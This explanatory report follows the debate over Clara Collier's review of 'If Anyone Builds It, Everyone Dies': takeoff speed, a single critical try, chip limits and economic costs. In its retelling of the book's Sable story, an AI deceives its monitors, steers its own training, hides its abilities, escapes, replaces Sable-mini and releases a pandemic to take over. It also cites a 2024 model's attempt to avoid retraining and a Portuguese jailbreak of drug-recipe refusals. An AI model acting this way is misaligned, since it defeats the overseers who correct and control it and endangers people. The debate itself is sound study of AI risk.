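# Clara Collier's review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, and the debate it started

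## The book, the review and why Collier thought the details mattered

Clara Collier's *More Was Possible* (September 2025) is a critical review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published the same month, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that the first superintelligent AI will kill everyone. A superintelligence, or ASI, is an AI that exceeds humanity as a whole at nearly all mental tasks. Collier edits Asterisk, the quarterly magazine that ran the review, which has close ties to effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good). She found the book easier to read than the authors' earlier work but "significantly less coherent", with examples that do not quite make sense and premises that the authors never fully explain. She advised newcomers to read Yudkowsky's old blog posts instead.

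Collier says she seriously worries about the danger of superintelligent AI, and so do most of the people who responded to her review.

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, at first to build a superintelligence. He soon came to fear what one might do and turned the organisation towards preventing a disaster. It is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, and Soares is its president. Collier dates the change of name to 2014, which is a year late but does not affect the dispute. MIRI (2013) announced the new name on 30 January 2013, after selling its Singularity Summit conference to Singularity University and agreeing to give up the confusingly similar name. Collier's date for Soares's promotion is right. Soares wrote in June 2015 that he had become executive director the week before.

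Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, wrote the fullest answer to the review, *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He posted it on LessWrong, the forum that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, and Collier replied in the comments.

### The argument in outline

Harms reprints, with approval, a summary of the book by the forecaster Peter Wildeford. Shortened, it runs like this:

1. Superintelligence is possible, and sooner or later someone will build it. Machines have advantages over brains in speed and memory. Chess and Go programs did not stop at the level of the best human players.
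2. Nobody knows how to give such an AI the goals its makers intend. This is the problem of alignment, and an AI with other goals is misaligned. Modern AI is "grown, not crafted", in the authors' phrase: an automatic process adjusts an enormous number of numerical settings until the system performs well, and no engineer writes the goals in by hand.
3. Training an AI to be generally competent gives it goals anyway, as a side effect, and they will not be human ones. Intelligence does not bring kindness with it.
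4. Almost any such goals leave no place for humans. Whatever the AI wants, it will do better with more resources and with nobody able to switch it off. It need not hate anyone.
5. Humanity gets one chance. If the first AI able to take over the world is misaligned, it will take over, and nobody will be around to correct the mistake.
6. So nobody should build it, and governments should halt large-scale AI development everywhere.

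Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the fourth step with a comparison to housing. People do not make sure their homes contain a prime number of stones, because nothing they want depends on it. They argue that an AI with alien purposes would have about as little reason to make sure the future contains flourishing people.

The first four steps fill most of the book's first part. The second part, chapters seven to nine, is a story in which an AI called Sable, built by a fictional company called Galvanic, takes over the world. In the third part, the authors explain why they expect current safety plans to fail and what they want governments to do. Wildeford adds a fallback, which the authors also accept, that readers who are not ready for a halt should at least want governments to prepare the means for one.

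Kelsey Piper also found gaps here. In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, Piper agreed with about half of the book and complained of having to reconstruct the rest. Piper identified two premises that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on but barely defend. One is that nobody can soon build a superintelligence that just answers questions well and has no long-term goals of its own. The other is that waiting for clearer warning signs makes no sense, because there have been plenty already. Someone who doubts the first premise can accept that a superintelligence with its own goals would be lethal and still expect the companies to build something tamer, like a much better ChatGPT.

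Collier's own complaint is about how the dangerous AI comes about, and following it requires a few terms. An *intelligence explosion*, or FOOM, is a feedback loop in which AIs become good at AI research and build better AIs, which improve their successors even faster, until one far exceeds humanity. *Fast takeoff* means that AI goes quickly from below human level to above it on most tasks, whatever the cause. A *discontinuity* is a jump in capability so large that lessons from earlier systems may no longer apply. A takeoff can be fast without a discontinuity, for example if an AI's abilities doubled every month along a smooth curve. *Gradualism* is the view that AI will improve in steps small enough for people to learn from each one. The *critical try*, a phrase from the comments under Harms's post, is the "one chance" of step five, the first AI that would take control of the world if it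 were misaligned.

### From the story to the policy

Collier reports that two prominent bloggers, Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz, recommended the book to general readers while doubting parts of it. She understood the temptation to do the same, since anyone who fears an AI takeover has some reason to welcome a book that makes the public fear it too. But she declined to recommend it. She argued that "details matter" because slightly different stories of how AI might take over call for quite different research and laws.

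If AI improves gradually, several companies have systems of similar strength, and the early ones misbehave in ways their makers notice, then it is worth studying those systems, auditing the companies, using some AIs to monitor others and tightening the rules as evidence comes in. But if the first dangerous system has no useful precedent, most of that work would achieve little, and the sensible response is to stop development. Piper reports that Yudkowsky compares the situation to an aircraft with an even chance of crashing on take-off, which should be grounded before engineers start work on it.

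At least one other reader reasons as Collier says people will. Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, liked the first two parts of the book. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED* he says he would happily accept a weaker thesis, that it is "pretty unclear" whether humanity will survive and that society should demand that AI developers keep the risk of extinction extremely low. But he thinks the authors fail to justify their stronger thesis, so he prefers relatively incremental measures to the halt they propose.

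MIRI's governance researchers have an answer to this that doesn't assume doom is certain. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted the kind of treaty the book calls for, which they published in November 2025. They argue that a 10% chance of extinction would be enough to justify it, since regulators of nuclear power and other hazardous industries take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. If they are right, someone can doubt much of what Yudkowsky and Soares say and still support the halt.

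The answer only partly meets Collier's point. A 10% risk is an excellent reason to do something drastic. But to choose a halt that might last decades over less drastic measures, one must also believe that those measures would leave much of the risk in place, and that depends on whether people can learn from weaker AIs in time. Scher and colleagues argue for this separately. They write that nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire dangerous abilities, so a plan to pause later may take effect too late.

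Collier is less convincing when she says the policy rests on three beliefs: that the danger will come from a single AI, that other systems will be unable to monitor or counter it, and that its skill at rewriting its own code will make the amount of hardware it has "largely irrelevant". Harms disputes all three. Yudkowsky and Soares leave open whether there will be one such AI or thousands, and they think people can monitor an AI until it is clever enough to escape. Harms had never heard anyone seriously make the claim about hardware and asked for a source. That belief would also be an odd reason to limit chips, since there would be little point in counting hardware if it hardly mattered.

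The limit is so low because training methods are expected to keep improving at their past rate, even without an intelligence explosion. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed to train an AI to a given level by two-thirds each year. On that trend, 16 chips could do after four years what takes about 1,300 of the same chips at the start. So a limit that looks absurdly strict in the first year would be loose by the fifth, which is why their treaty also restricts research into better training methods.

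### Eight chips and the world economy

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that nobody should own more than eight of the most powerful GPUs of 2024, the chips that train and run AI, without international monitoring. They set this limit low deliberately. When Collier wrote, companies were using tens of thousands of GPUs for a single leading model. She says that to "more mainstream AI safety organizations", the book's position means giving up valuable work for policies that "can't be implemented and would tank the global economy if they were". She doesn't name any of the organisations or give figures.

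Harms asked how people would become poorer. The H100, a leading AI chip made by Nvidia, cost around $30,000 in mid-2025, so eight of them would cost about $240,000, and hardly anyone keeps such specialised equipment at home. People could go on using the AI they already have. Harms granted that they would miss the gains from the next generation, but said this would not make them poorer than they are now.

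The treaty drafts match Harms's description and add numbers. *Article V: Chip Consolidation*, part of the draft on the book's website, sets the threshold at the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000, though the drafters say it might have to drop to eight. Large data centres could stay in private hands under inspection. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a monitored building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations, the amount of training at which the prohibition begins. That limit is low by industry standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly four times as much, so it would be illegal to train another model like it.

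The drafters concede that the limit would be hard to enforce at small sites. They write in the notes to Article V that sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and sites with 10,000 probably are too, but that it is unclear whether sites with 1,000 are, and that finding sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. They chose a limit of 16 partly because lower limits are harder to police, which counts against the book's limit of eight. Scher and colleagues also accept that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. "Can't be implemented" is therefore too strong as a claim about engineering, at least for the large data centres that matter most, but about right as a description of politics in 2025.

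The economic charge is harder to settle because it involves two policies. Registering chips would cost little, but stopping AI development would cost more. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets and give up useful AI capabilities. In the LessWrong thread under Harms's post, commenters guessed at the size of those costs, and mostly presented their answers as guesses. One reckoned that more than 10% of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, depended on AI, and that AI investment made up perhaps 20% of current US economic growth, so a ban would cause a large market crash and possibly a small recession. Another thought "tanking" the economy had to mean something worse, since governments often pass policies that reduce growth by a fifth. A third, who favoured the ban anyway, objected that the harm would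 last, because a ban would cut off a main source of future growth and slower growth keeps much of humanity poor. Someone else proposed counting any fall of more than 10% in the S&P 500 as tanking the economy, and added that rival safety plans would probably do similar damage, because they too involve slowing or stopping AI at some point.

If the American economy grows by 2% a year and AI investment supplies a fifth of that, losing the investment would cut growth to 1.6%. That would be disappointing, but a recession would also require the effects of the crash itself, as households and firms that had counted on their shares cut their spending. A 10% fall in share prices is also a poor test, since markets have had many such falls without a slump. The figures are all for the United States, whereas Collier wrote about the global economy.

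"Tank" can fairly mean a stock market crash with a real chance of an American recession, but nobody in the exchange produced evidence for a worldwide collapse. Harms's distinction between lost gains and poverty works for the benefits of AI models that nobody has built yet, but not for a construction worker whose data centre is cancelled or a pension fund full of technology shares. Harms addresses the latter only in a footnote conceding that Nvidia's share price would fall. The economic losses also grow with delay. One commenter pointed out that five years earlier hardly any stock market value had depended on AI, and asked whether the problem would be better or worse in another five.

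### Whether allies should criticise

Some readers objected mainly to Collier publishing the review at all, or to its tone. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) collected these complaints in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The best known is from the writer Aella, who was speaking of critical reviews in general. She compared them to scientists responding to a colleague's book that warns the public about an asteroid heading for Earth. The scientists write that the book isn't very good and that, although they don't dispute the trajectory, their colleague never answers their objection that the asteroid is 20% slower. Aella wished more reviewers would say that they too are very worried before criticizing the book.

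The comparison assumes too much to work as an argument against Collier. An asteroid's speed affects whether one should deflect it only if it determines how many attempts there will be, and Collier and the authors disagree about the number of attempts. But the comparison was sound advice on presentation, because Collier had put her own worry in a parenthesis, deep in a paragraph about something else. In her reply to Harms, she wrote that many readers had not understood her position and that this was probably a rhetorical mistake of hers. She said she would have agreed with a book claiming "an unacceptably high chance" that everyone might die, a view readers could not have guessed from the review's last page.

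Mowshowitz, whose own review was highly positive, called Collier's "very disappointing". He reports that Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI, considered it one of the lowest-quality reviews the book received. Mowshowitz did not go that far. He thought there were worse reviews in places where he expected nothing better, but this one disappointed him because of Asterisk's usual standards. He does not endorse the book's proposed ban, but he thinks authors who believe only an extreme measure will work should say so.

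The review did some harm of the kind Aella had in mind. The economist Tyler Cowen, who did not review the book, included Collier's piece in a list of links on his blog along with other negative reactions. Mowshowitz calls the selection strategic and dismissive of a book that Cowen did not even name. Readers who followed the link would have found that Collier expects AI to be dangerous, but some will have noticed only that another clever person disliked the book. This cannot have surprised Collier, who had written that, "in my heart of hearts", she cared less about whether the book raised awareness than about whether its arguments were solid.

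The book's defenders were open to criticism. Harms asked for allies to point out every flaw, and for "a thousand books" on the risks in different styles. Mowshowitz praised a review by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who called the book deeply flawed but opened by listing points on which he and the authors agree, including that the alignment problem is unsolved and very hard. This was more or less what Aella had asked for. The more serious charge against Collier was inaccuracy. Mowshowitz complained that reading her felt like "arguing with a phantom", because she had attacked the book for relying on an intelligence explosion, which he and Harms thought its argument did not need.

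## Does the book's case depend on a sudden jump in AI capability?

Harms and Mowshowitz were answering an earlier version of the review. Collier has since rewritten some of the passages they objected to, so parts of their replies now attack words that have gone from Asterisk's site. Both versions make the same main argument, which runs roughly like this:

1. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a superintelligence, whoever builds it, is all but certain to kill everyone.
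2. They can be that sure only if people get a single chance to align it. With several chances, people would learn from their failures.
3. A single chance means near-certain failure only if earlier, weaker AIs have taught people too little.
4. Earlier AIs will teach too little only if the dangerous one is radically different from them, which requires a sudden jump in capability.
5. The book barely defends the idea of such a jump, so it fails to support its own conclusion.

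In the first version of her review, Collier described the jump as an intelligence explosion. Harms quotes the central passage, where she complained that the book's introduction gives the idea only two sentences even though it is "load-bearing for everything that follows". In the present version, Collier makes the same complaint about fast takeoff but no longer calls it "load-bearing". She adds that Yudkowsky, responding to the earlier text, denied that his arguments depend on fast takeoff. She disagrees, writing that without "some radical discontinuity" it is very hard to believe either that doom is certain or that every attempt to prevent it must fail.

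The revision is incomplete. Near the start of the review, Collier still calls FOOM "essential" to MIRI's belief that a superintelligence will want to kill everyone, and says that this story makes up about two-thirds of the book. So the critics' answers to the old claim still partly apply.

### Harms's reply

Harms agrees that MIRI has talked about an intelligence explosion since its earliest days, and says he and Yudkowsky both think one is at least somewhat likely. But he expects catastrophe even if AI improves fairly slowly. He argues that the first four steps in Wildeford's summary of the book, from the possibility of superintelligence to its reasons for seeking power, hold at any speed. He accepts that slow progress might give people time to acquire the skills they lack, but says the AIs would still be alien and opaque. He guesses that Collier sees an intelligence explosion as necessary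 only for the fifth step, the claim that humanity gets one chance.

The book's online supplement takes the same position. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that takeoff speed "doesn't affect the outcome". Their argument requires only that AIs keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people. They think a sudden takeoff is decently likely, and list ways it could happen, such as AIs building smarter AIs or a laboratory finding some last missing piece. They use this possibility to argue for acting early. They compare waiting to watching early hominids make fire and asking to be woken when they are halfway to the Moon, a point that took millions of years to reach and left only two days of the journey.

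Harms also separates the speed of takeoff from the number of AIs. A very fast takeoff might let the first superintelligence seize everything, and he believes this is Yudkowsky's default guess. But he sees no reason why several AIs couldn't take off together, which is the premise of his 2016 novel *Crystal Society*. Mowshowitz adds that several AIs of similar strength would make matters worse, because companies in a close race have less room for error and less to spend on safety. That is plausible while the AIs are racing, but it doesn't show that rival AIs could never expose or obstruct one another. Harms and Mowshowitz have shown that the book's case doesn't require there to be only one AI, but not that the number of AIs has no effect on the odds of disaster.

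Harms's most useful argument uses the example of an asteroid. Suppose astronomers detect one so late that there is time for only one attempt to deflect it. Space agencies already have spacecraft and know a great deal that would help, but they still get only one attempt, because everyone dies if it fails. Familiarity with the problem doesn't make the failure any less global or irreversible.

On this view, people could have only one chance even if they had already learned something. This is also a reply to Collier's statement that if progress is continuous, "we'll have more than one shot at the goal". The best interpretation Harms can find is that people would practice on weaker AIs, much as a role-playing game player fights minor enemies before the final one. He thinks there is some truth in this, but he calls it learning from failures on related and probably easier goals, which isn't the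 same as a second attempt at the hard one.

The asteroid example is less helpful to the book's conclusion. An agency that had already deflected a hundred smaller asteroids might have good odds on its one attempt at the large one. Harms separates the number of attempts from how much people know beforehand, so having only one attempt no longer implies near-certain failure. Yudkowsky and Soares then need a separate reason to think people will know too little.

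### The comparison with AI 2027

Collier had used *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, to show how unusual MIRI's view is. Even that group, she wrote, expects several competing AIs to become more capable and more power-seeking over some years, with "plenty of chances to catch them in the act".

Harms thinks Collier misread *AI 2027*. It extrapolates fairly predictable trends and ends in an intelligence explosion that kills everyone, so smooth progress and an explosion are compatible. He says the competing AIs matter mainly because the race makes caution harder. He also doesn't think the book and *AI 2027* differ over warnings. The book describes a scenario in which officials argue in a president's office about whether to proceed. The cautious ones prevail for a time, until foreign spies steal a copy of the AI and more reckless people run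 it. Harms says developers already see a steady trickle of warning signs, but none blatant enough to make most developers change course.

In her reply, Collier explained the contrast differently. She wrote that the people in *AI 2027* fail "for pretty plausible, conditional, human reasons", and that someone in their position could have succeeded. She takes the book to say that nobody could. This distinction is better than the one in her review, and it has nothing to do with speed. It is also about how certain the authors are, which became the main subject of the exchange.

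### What Collier gave up

Collier conceded that FOOM was the wrong word. Her drafts had tried to distinguish between an intelligence explosion, fast takeoff and a radical discontinuity, and she had settled on the most extreme formulation, "which I now agree is not accurate". But she maintained the narrower claim that the book's case needs a radical discontinuity between the first dangerous AI and earlier ones, of the kind she finds in the Sable story. Without one, she finds the case "maybe plausible" but not certain. She thinks there is a strong argument that gradual progress might keep everyone safe, and that the book doesn't address it adequately.

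Harms liked that formulation. He agreed that the book "fails to provide an argument that it's certain" that superintelligence would kill everyone, and said he would be somewhat sceptical of any reader who got Yudkowsky's level of confidence from it. He also rejected the defence that the book only says people will die if they build superintelligence with today's alignment techniques, because what matters is how good the techniques will be when somebody builds it, which is hard to predict. But he had never expected the book to offer a watertight proof, and thought Collier was marking it down for lacking one.

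One commenter in the thread took a middle position, reading the authors as saying that doom is obvious unless people learn something new and surprising. That claim is stronger than calling doom a serious risk but weaker than claiming to have proved it. Collier replied that she understood the authors to be calling doom *inevitable*, and quoted the book's line "If anyone anywhere builds superintelligence, everyone everywhere dies". The word matters to her because there is only one policy to choose if disaster is inevitable, but risks have to be compared if it is only possible.

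Another commenter added a caveat that both of them had left out, which is that Yudkowsky and Soares are talking about building superintelligence *soon*, before the world has prepared to an unprecedented degree. Harms says that they can both imagine a future Earth where people are wiser and know more, and could and should build it safely. This makes the book's claim more modest than its title. It doesn't justify the book's certainty, though, since "soon" may still allow for several generations of AI, and people could learn from each.

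### Will there be a critical try?

One commenter under Harms's post disputes the premise of the argument's second step. The commenter expects AIs to gain control gradually over successive releases, with companies correcting the faults of one release in the next, and no single AI ever taking over. The commenter compares this with genetically engineered people. If the technology kept improving, such people would eventually be stronger and cleverer than everyone else, and would gradually gain more of the wealth and senior jobs, but nobody would ever build "the superhuman" and no particular birth would decide the future.

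The critical try need not be the first human-level AI, or even the first superintelligence. The commenter who defined the term replied that there are two ways to resist the argument. One is to say that no AI will ever be the critical try, because there will always be enough checks to contain a failure and try again. The other is to accept that such an AI will exist but expect people to be ready for it, helped by earlier AIs and the institutions that have grown up around them.

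The first answer is hard to defend, because the commenter who proposed it concedes that the engineered people would at some point be able to seize power by force. If they had bad intentions, it would then be too late for everyone else to stop them, although nobody could say exactly when it became too late. A gradual transfer of power would therefore still have a critical period, rather than a single critical try. Another commenter similarly objected that the point of no return may come well before any visible takeover, without any warning sign.

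In her reply, Collier gives a better reason to doubt that the threshold is fixed. She denies that there is "a certain IQ" at which an AI becomes able to take over the world. Whether it can depends both on its abilities and on what people do to stop it, with or without the help of other AIs. She expects a wide range of capability in which AIs outperform human experts but can't defeat humanity on their own. If so, better defences could postpone the critical try and give people more generations of AI to study first. Eventually, though, some AI may be strong enough to overcome the defences of its time, and Collier doesn't claim otherwise.

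### How much the lessons carry over

Some numbers invented for this report make the remaining disagreement easier to see. Suppose that an attempt to align a superintelligence today would fail with probability 0.99, and that five generations of weaker AI come before the critical try. If the lessons from each generation halve the chance of failure, the chance at the critical try is 0.99 × 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. If they reduce it by only a tenth each time, the chance is 0.99 × 0.9⁵, or about 0.58.

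In both cases, humanity has exactly one critical try and the same amount of practice before it, so the difference in risk comes entirely from how well the lessons transfer. If each generation removes a tenth of the remaining risk, it takes about 33 generations to bring the risk down to 0.03. On this model, the book's near-certainty requires the lessons to be almost worthless, since the risk stays above 0.95 after five generations only if each one removes less than 1% of it.

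The model may be wrong, because it assumes that every lesson helps a little. Alignment might be more like a safe with ten locks, where someone who has opened five has learned a lot but still can't get in. Harms imagines Yudkowsky giving Collier a similar answer, that present research is "insufficient" rather than irrelevant because civilisation won't manage to deal with every problem on a long list. Harms adds that lessons could also fail because an AI too weak to take over gains nothing by planning to, so the first AI able to succeed might also be the first to scheme seriously. Its behaviour could then change abruptly even if its abilities had grown smoothly. Harms regards this as a possibility and doesn't rest his case on it.

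Collier's fourth step is therefore too strong, since lessons can fail without a jump in capability. But someone who relies on the ten locks has to show that alignment resembles the locks, and someone who relies on hidden scheming has to show that weaker AIs would give no useful sign of scheming.

Will MacAskill, a philosopher and a co-founder of effective altruism, made a criticism similar to Collier's in his own short review, which a commenter quotes under Harms's post. He thinks that "sudden, sharp, large leaps in intelligence now look unlikely", and that the book moves from present AIs to vastly superhuman ones without discussing the period in between. In that period, people could use AIs of roughly human ability to help align slightly more capable ones, and then use those to help align the next. MacAskill expects the step from AI that can automate AI research to true superintelligence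 to take months or years, and contrasts this with the "days or seconds" that Yudkowsky entertained in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a paper on what an AI would gain by using its intelligence to improve itself.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which MacAskill co-wrote, argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. In his view, takeoff could be fast without a sudden jump in capability.

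MacAskill also quotes Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has argued with Yudkowsky for years. Christiano says that Yudkowsky often slides between two claims: that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, and that they can't learn anything about it from earlier failures. Christiano accepts the first and rejects the second. A commenter under Shlegeris's review thought Yudkowsky's second claim was closer to saying that people can't learn *enough* from those failures. That reading is fairer and the position is easier to defend, but it is also harder to be certain of, because it depends on how much people can learn.

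Shlegeris is sympathetic to the claim that everyone would die if somebody built superintelligence with current techniques in a world like today's. But he argues that the book often drops that qualification. To do that, it must show that the world won't have changed in ways that matter by the time somebody builds superintelligence. By then, decades may have passed, fairly powerful AIs may have been in use for some time, and researchers may have far more experience of AIs that misbehave. He says the book contains almost nothing on this.

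Mowshowitz complains that Shlegeris doesn't say what the changes will be. In the comments under Shlegeris's review, one reader warned that the changes could make matters worse, because it will be harder to stop once the economy depends on AI. Another compared the hope that AIs will help solve alignment in time to going from alchemy to a Moon landing that works on the first attempt in about three years, and thought this "only moderately crazy". A more hopeful commenter imagined developers spending just 5% of their effort on well-aimed alignment work throughout the takeoff, and still guessed there was a 50% chance that misaligned AIs would take over, which is far from certainty but would be enough to make most people want to stop.

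### From village idiot to Einstein

Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the intelligence of a village idiot and that of Einstein. In the current version of her review, Collier cites this as a failed prediction, saying that "we've had plenty of time in the intermediate zone". That sentence does not appear in the passage as Harms quotes it. Collier may have taken the point from Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the AI safety group Palisade Research. Ladish criticised her review for misrepresenting the authors, but told her she was close to a criticism he would make himself, that the prediction was understandable at the time but "has turned out to be quite wrong". He draws the same hopeful conclusion as MacAskill, that AIs which are not yet strongly superhuman might help with alignment.

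Wildeford agreed less with Collier. He called the book overconfident in his own review, but thought her focus on FOOM was a large distraction. Mowshowitz accepts that time in the gap is "a major source of hope" but still considers the old prediction more right than wrong, because AI will cross the gap in years rather than decades. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so by late 2026 people had had about four years to study AIs in that range. That is much longer than Yudkowsky expected, but short for building a science.

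Collier also points out that recent progress, though fast, has followed fairly predictable scaling laws, the regular patterns by which models improve as companies train them with more computation. Mowshowitz replies, much as Harms does, that continuous progress is no argument against a future explosion, because extending the same curves leads to one. But such an explosion would still not be the discontinuity Collier asks for. Mowshowitz also thinks that even so-called slow progress is fast enough to leave effectively one chance, though with many clear warnings first. If he is right, the danger is that generations of AI will come so close together that people have little time to learn from one before the next arrives.

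## The Sable story and what it assumes

Collier's best evidence that the book needs a discontinuity is the story in chapters seven to nine. Yudkowsky and Soares did not have a discontinuity in mind when they wrote it. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, part of the book's online supplement, they write that they wanted "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario". They say Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the plot could have jumped from the opening of chapter seven to the contents of chapter nine.

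### What happens in the story

Sable has three technical advances over earlier AIs. It has a long-term memory, so it can learn things and remember them (p. 117). It also has parallel scaling, meaning it thinks better the more machines it runs on. The book compares this to 200,000 brains sharing their memories, rather than 200,000 people talking to each other. The third advance is that it talks in English but reasons in neuralese, which consists of lists of 16,384 numbers (p. 118). AI companies in the story reassure themselves that other AIs can translate a little of this reasoning back into words.

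Galvanic leaves Sable to think overnight, for sixteen hours, about a large set of mathematics problems. Page 119 gives the amount of thinking. Each of 200,000 GPUs produces 100 vectors (the lists of numbers) per second, and sixteen hours contain 57,600 seconds:

100 × 200,000 × 57,600 = 1.152 × 10¹² vectors

Suppose a vector is worth one English word. Someone who thinks 200 words a minute for sixteen hours a day thinks 192,000 words a day, or about 70 million a year. Yudkowsky and Soares give a figure of fourteen thousand years of human thought, which is right for one trillion words. The full 1.15 trillion would take about 16,400 years, or longer if a vector holds more meaning than a word.

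Each GPU's share of this is 5.76 million vectors, or thirty days of human thought. Parallel scaling makes the night's work more like one mind thinking for sixteen thousand years than like 200,000 people each thinking alone for a month, so it probably matters more to the plot than the other two advances.

Galvanic is fairly careful. It has trained Sable not to escape, using half a dozen "clever tricks" that all worked on earlier models. It also has AI supervisors and honeypots, which are fake opportunities to misbehave. *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?* explains that this was meant to keep readers from thinking Sable succeeds only because the book is cynical about AI companies. But on pages 121 to 123, Sable thinks for so long that its concepts change, and an alarm that should go off doesn't. The book compares this to an alarm for thoughts about gods who throw lightning bolts.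 The alarm might work in both English and Spanish, but it would miss someone who had started thinking about electricity and air pressure.

Sable knows that Galvanic will train it the next day on the answers it produces. Training strengthens the thinking that leads to good answers, so Sable solves some of the problems while repeating the thoughts it wants its later versions to have (p. 128). It could also prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, but doesn't because a proof would attract too much attention.

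Copies of Sable then escape and spread. When Galvanic makes a smaller model, Sable-mini, the copies replace it with their own version (p. 136). Sable builds a narrow biomedical AI (p. 144), releases a pandemic that comes in several waves, and takes control of the world. It becomes vastly superintelligent only after that.

### Does Sable wake up overnight?

In her reply to Harms, Clara Collier wrote that Sable "quite literally wakes up overnight" with a new ability and desire to escape and take over the world. One commenter answered that Sable tries solutions until one works, as AIs always have, and is simply better at it. Another thought it plausible that every sentence in one of Collier's paragraphs about the story was false.

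Collier wrote that Sable realises for the first time that it "wants" new skills and can change itself to get them. The respondent quoted the book in reply: "Are Sable's new thoughts unprecedented? Not really." The book then says that AIs were already thinking about how to avoid retraining in 2024. Wanting to avoid retraining isn't quite the same as wanting new skills, but the book clearly doesn't present Sable's desires as entirely new. Collier then narrowed her claim to Sable's ability to make itself a better reasoner during training, and the respondent agreed that this was new. On page 128, the book compares the trick to something Anthropic's Claude tried in 2024 but calls Sable's version much more sophisticated, so it gives a precedent for attempting the trick but not for succeeding at it.

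Collier was also right that Sable comes up with its first successful plan to escape. The respondent later called Collier's sentence only borderline false, but pointed out that any story of gradual progress must contain a first success. Earlier versions of Sable had apparently tried to escape and fallen into honeypots. A first success is not evidence of a discontinuity, since a high jumper who improves by a centimetre a month will also clear a given bar for the first time on a particular day.

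Collier was wrong to say that Sable develops neuralese. In the book, human engineers build it in from the start. She admitted that she should have been more specific.

She had also attributed the whole change to one breakthrough, parallel scaling. The respondent correctly noted that the book lists three, but three advances arriving together could make a bigger jump than one. The respondent's better argument is that real AIs improve this way too. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, by this account, OpenAI introduced extensive training with tools and memory, training on hard problems with a scratchpad for reasoning, and large amounts of AI-generated data. The respondent expected reality to be a bit smoother than the Sable story, but placed the story at about the 80th percentile of strangeness, well short of magic.

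That makes Sable more believable, but it also supports Collier's argument. Developers could apply much of what they learned from GPT-4 to GPT-5. If Sable is another step of the same kind, the book has to explain why its makers' experience fails them this time.

### When the monitors stop understanding

Another commenter used the book's own explanation, the change in Sable's concepts, to repair Collier's argument. The commenter argued that although engineers built the neuralese, on page 123 Sable develops a new way of thinking that both makes it more capable and defeats the oversight tools, and that a more continuous story might not include such a moment. Collier said this was the point she had wanted to make.

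The same commenter thought Yudkowsky and Soares had a good answer. An update could scramble an AI's reasoning enough to defeat the monitors without making it smarter. Or a company might relax its guardrails as an experiment because it worried they were blocking too many useful thoughts. An AI that understood the situation would then behave well until the company made the change permanent. Neither case requires a jump in capability, though both require the company not to notice that its oversight has weakened.

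Yudkowsky and Soares allow that, with more thorough monitoring, Galvanic might have noticed the problem and aborted the run, but they write that another company with fewer safeguards would then have gone ahead. That is a believable way for the world to end, but it depends on people failing to cooperate. Collier found similar human failures plausible in *AI 2027*, but she denies that they are inevitable.

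*If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026), a film by 80,000 Hours, retells the story without any of the three advances and introduces it as "our spin on that scenario". The AI in Context video team at 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, made the film after interviewing Soares for five hours. In this version, Sable reasons in words, runs as many separate copies, and retrains itself directly instead of influencing Galvanic's next update. The team explains in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that it made some changes to fit the story into 40 minutes and others to show that more capable versions of existing technology might be enough to create the danger.

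The film supports Harms's claim that the new scaling law isn't essential to the story, but it can't show that the simpler version is likely. An AI that reasons in words also leaves a record for people to read, so the film's Sable needs some other way to get past its monitors. One LessWrong commenter had already suggested sarcasm. If an earnest AI discovered it, a humourless overseer could read every word and still miss the meaning. But a company could train a better overseer to recognise sarcasm.

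### "Shallow" tricks and "deep" capabilities

Collier objected more fundamentally to the book's prediction that companies will keep developing AI until one is smart enough for "deep capabilities to win, in the inevitable clash with shallow tricks". She called this "rhetorically cheap". Anyone who describes the safeguards as shallow and the capabilities as deep will conclude that the safeguards lose, but that description is "just a decision about how to use adjectives". She asked what a deep solution would involve and how anyone could recognise one. She doubted that the same process would give an AI both superhuman technical skill and superhuman long-term planning, or that either would make it seek power. She also asked why all the copies of Sable stay perfectly loyal to one another.

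The main respondent agreed that the book expects safeguards to fail at some level of intelligence, and said that the chapter before the story argues for this at length. Another commenter imagined people controlling AIs that control more advanced AIs, and so on, and thought the people at the top would eventually stop having a role, much as in chess, where a human working with a computer now makes more mistakes than the computer alone. But this commenter also thought gradual control would probably work if its supporters took seriously the book's examples from engineering, such as space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security. The commenter complained that most supporters instead use gradualism as an excuse not to.

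An example from the book shows how to define "shallow" without assuming the result. In late 2022, companies trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, and in 2024 users still found that asking in Portuguese helped them get round the refusals. A safeguard is shallow in this sense if it recognises the form of a request but misses the same content in another form. People can test for that before they release an AI.

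On this definition, Collier is too harsh when she says we learn nothing about the world from the word "shallow", since some safeguards really were shallow. But Yudkowsky and Soares can call the outcome "inevitable" only if every future safeguard will be shallow compared with the AI it restrains. A few failures from 2022 to 2024 can't establish that, and people who knew about the Portuguese problem could include Portuguese in their next round of training. How well safeguards work on present models is a separate dispute.

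### Self-improvement and molecular machines

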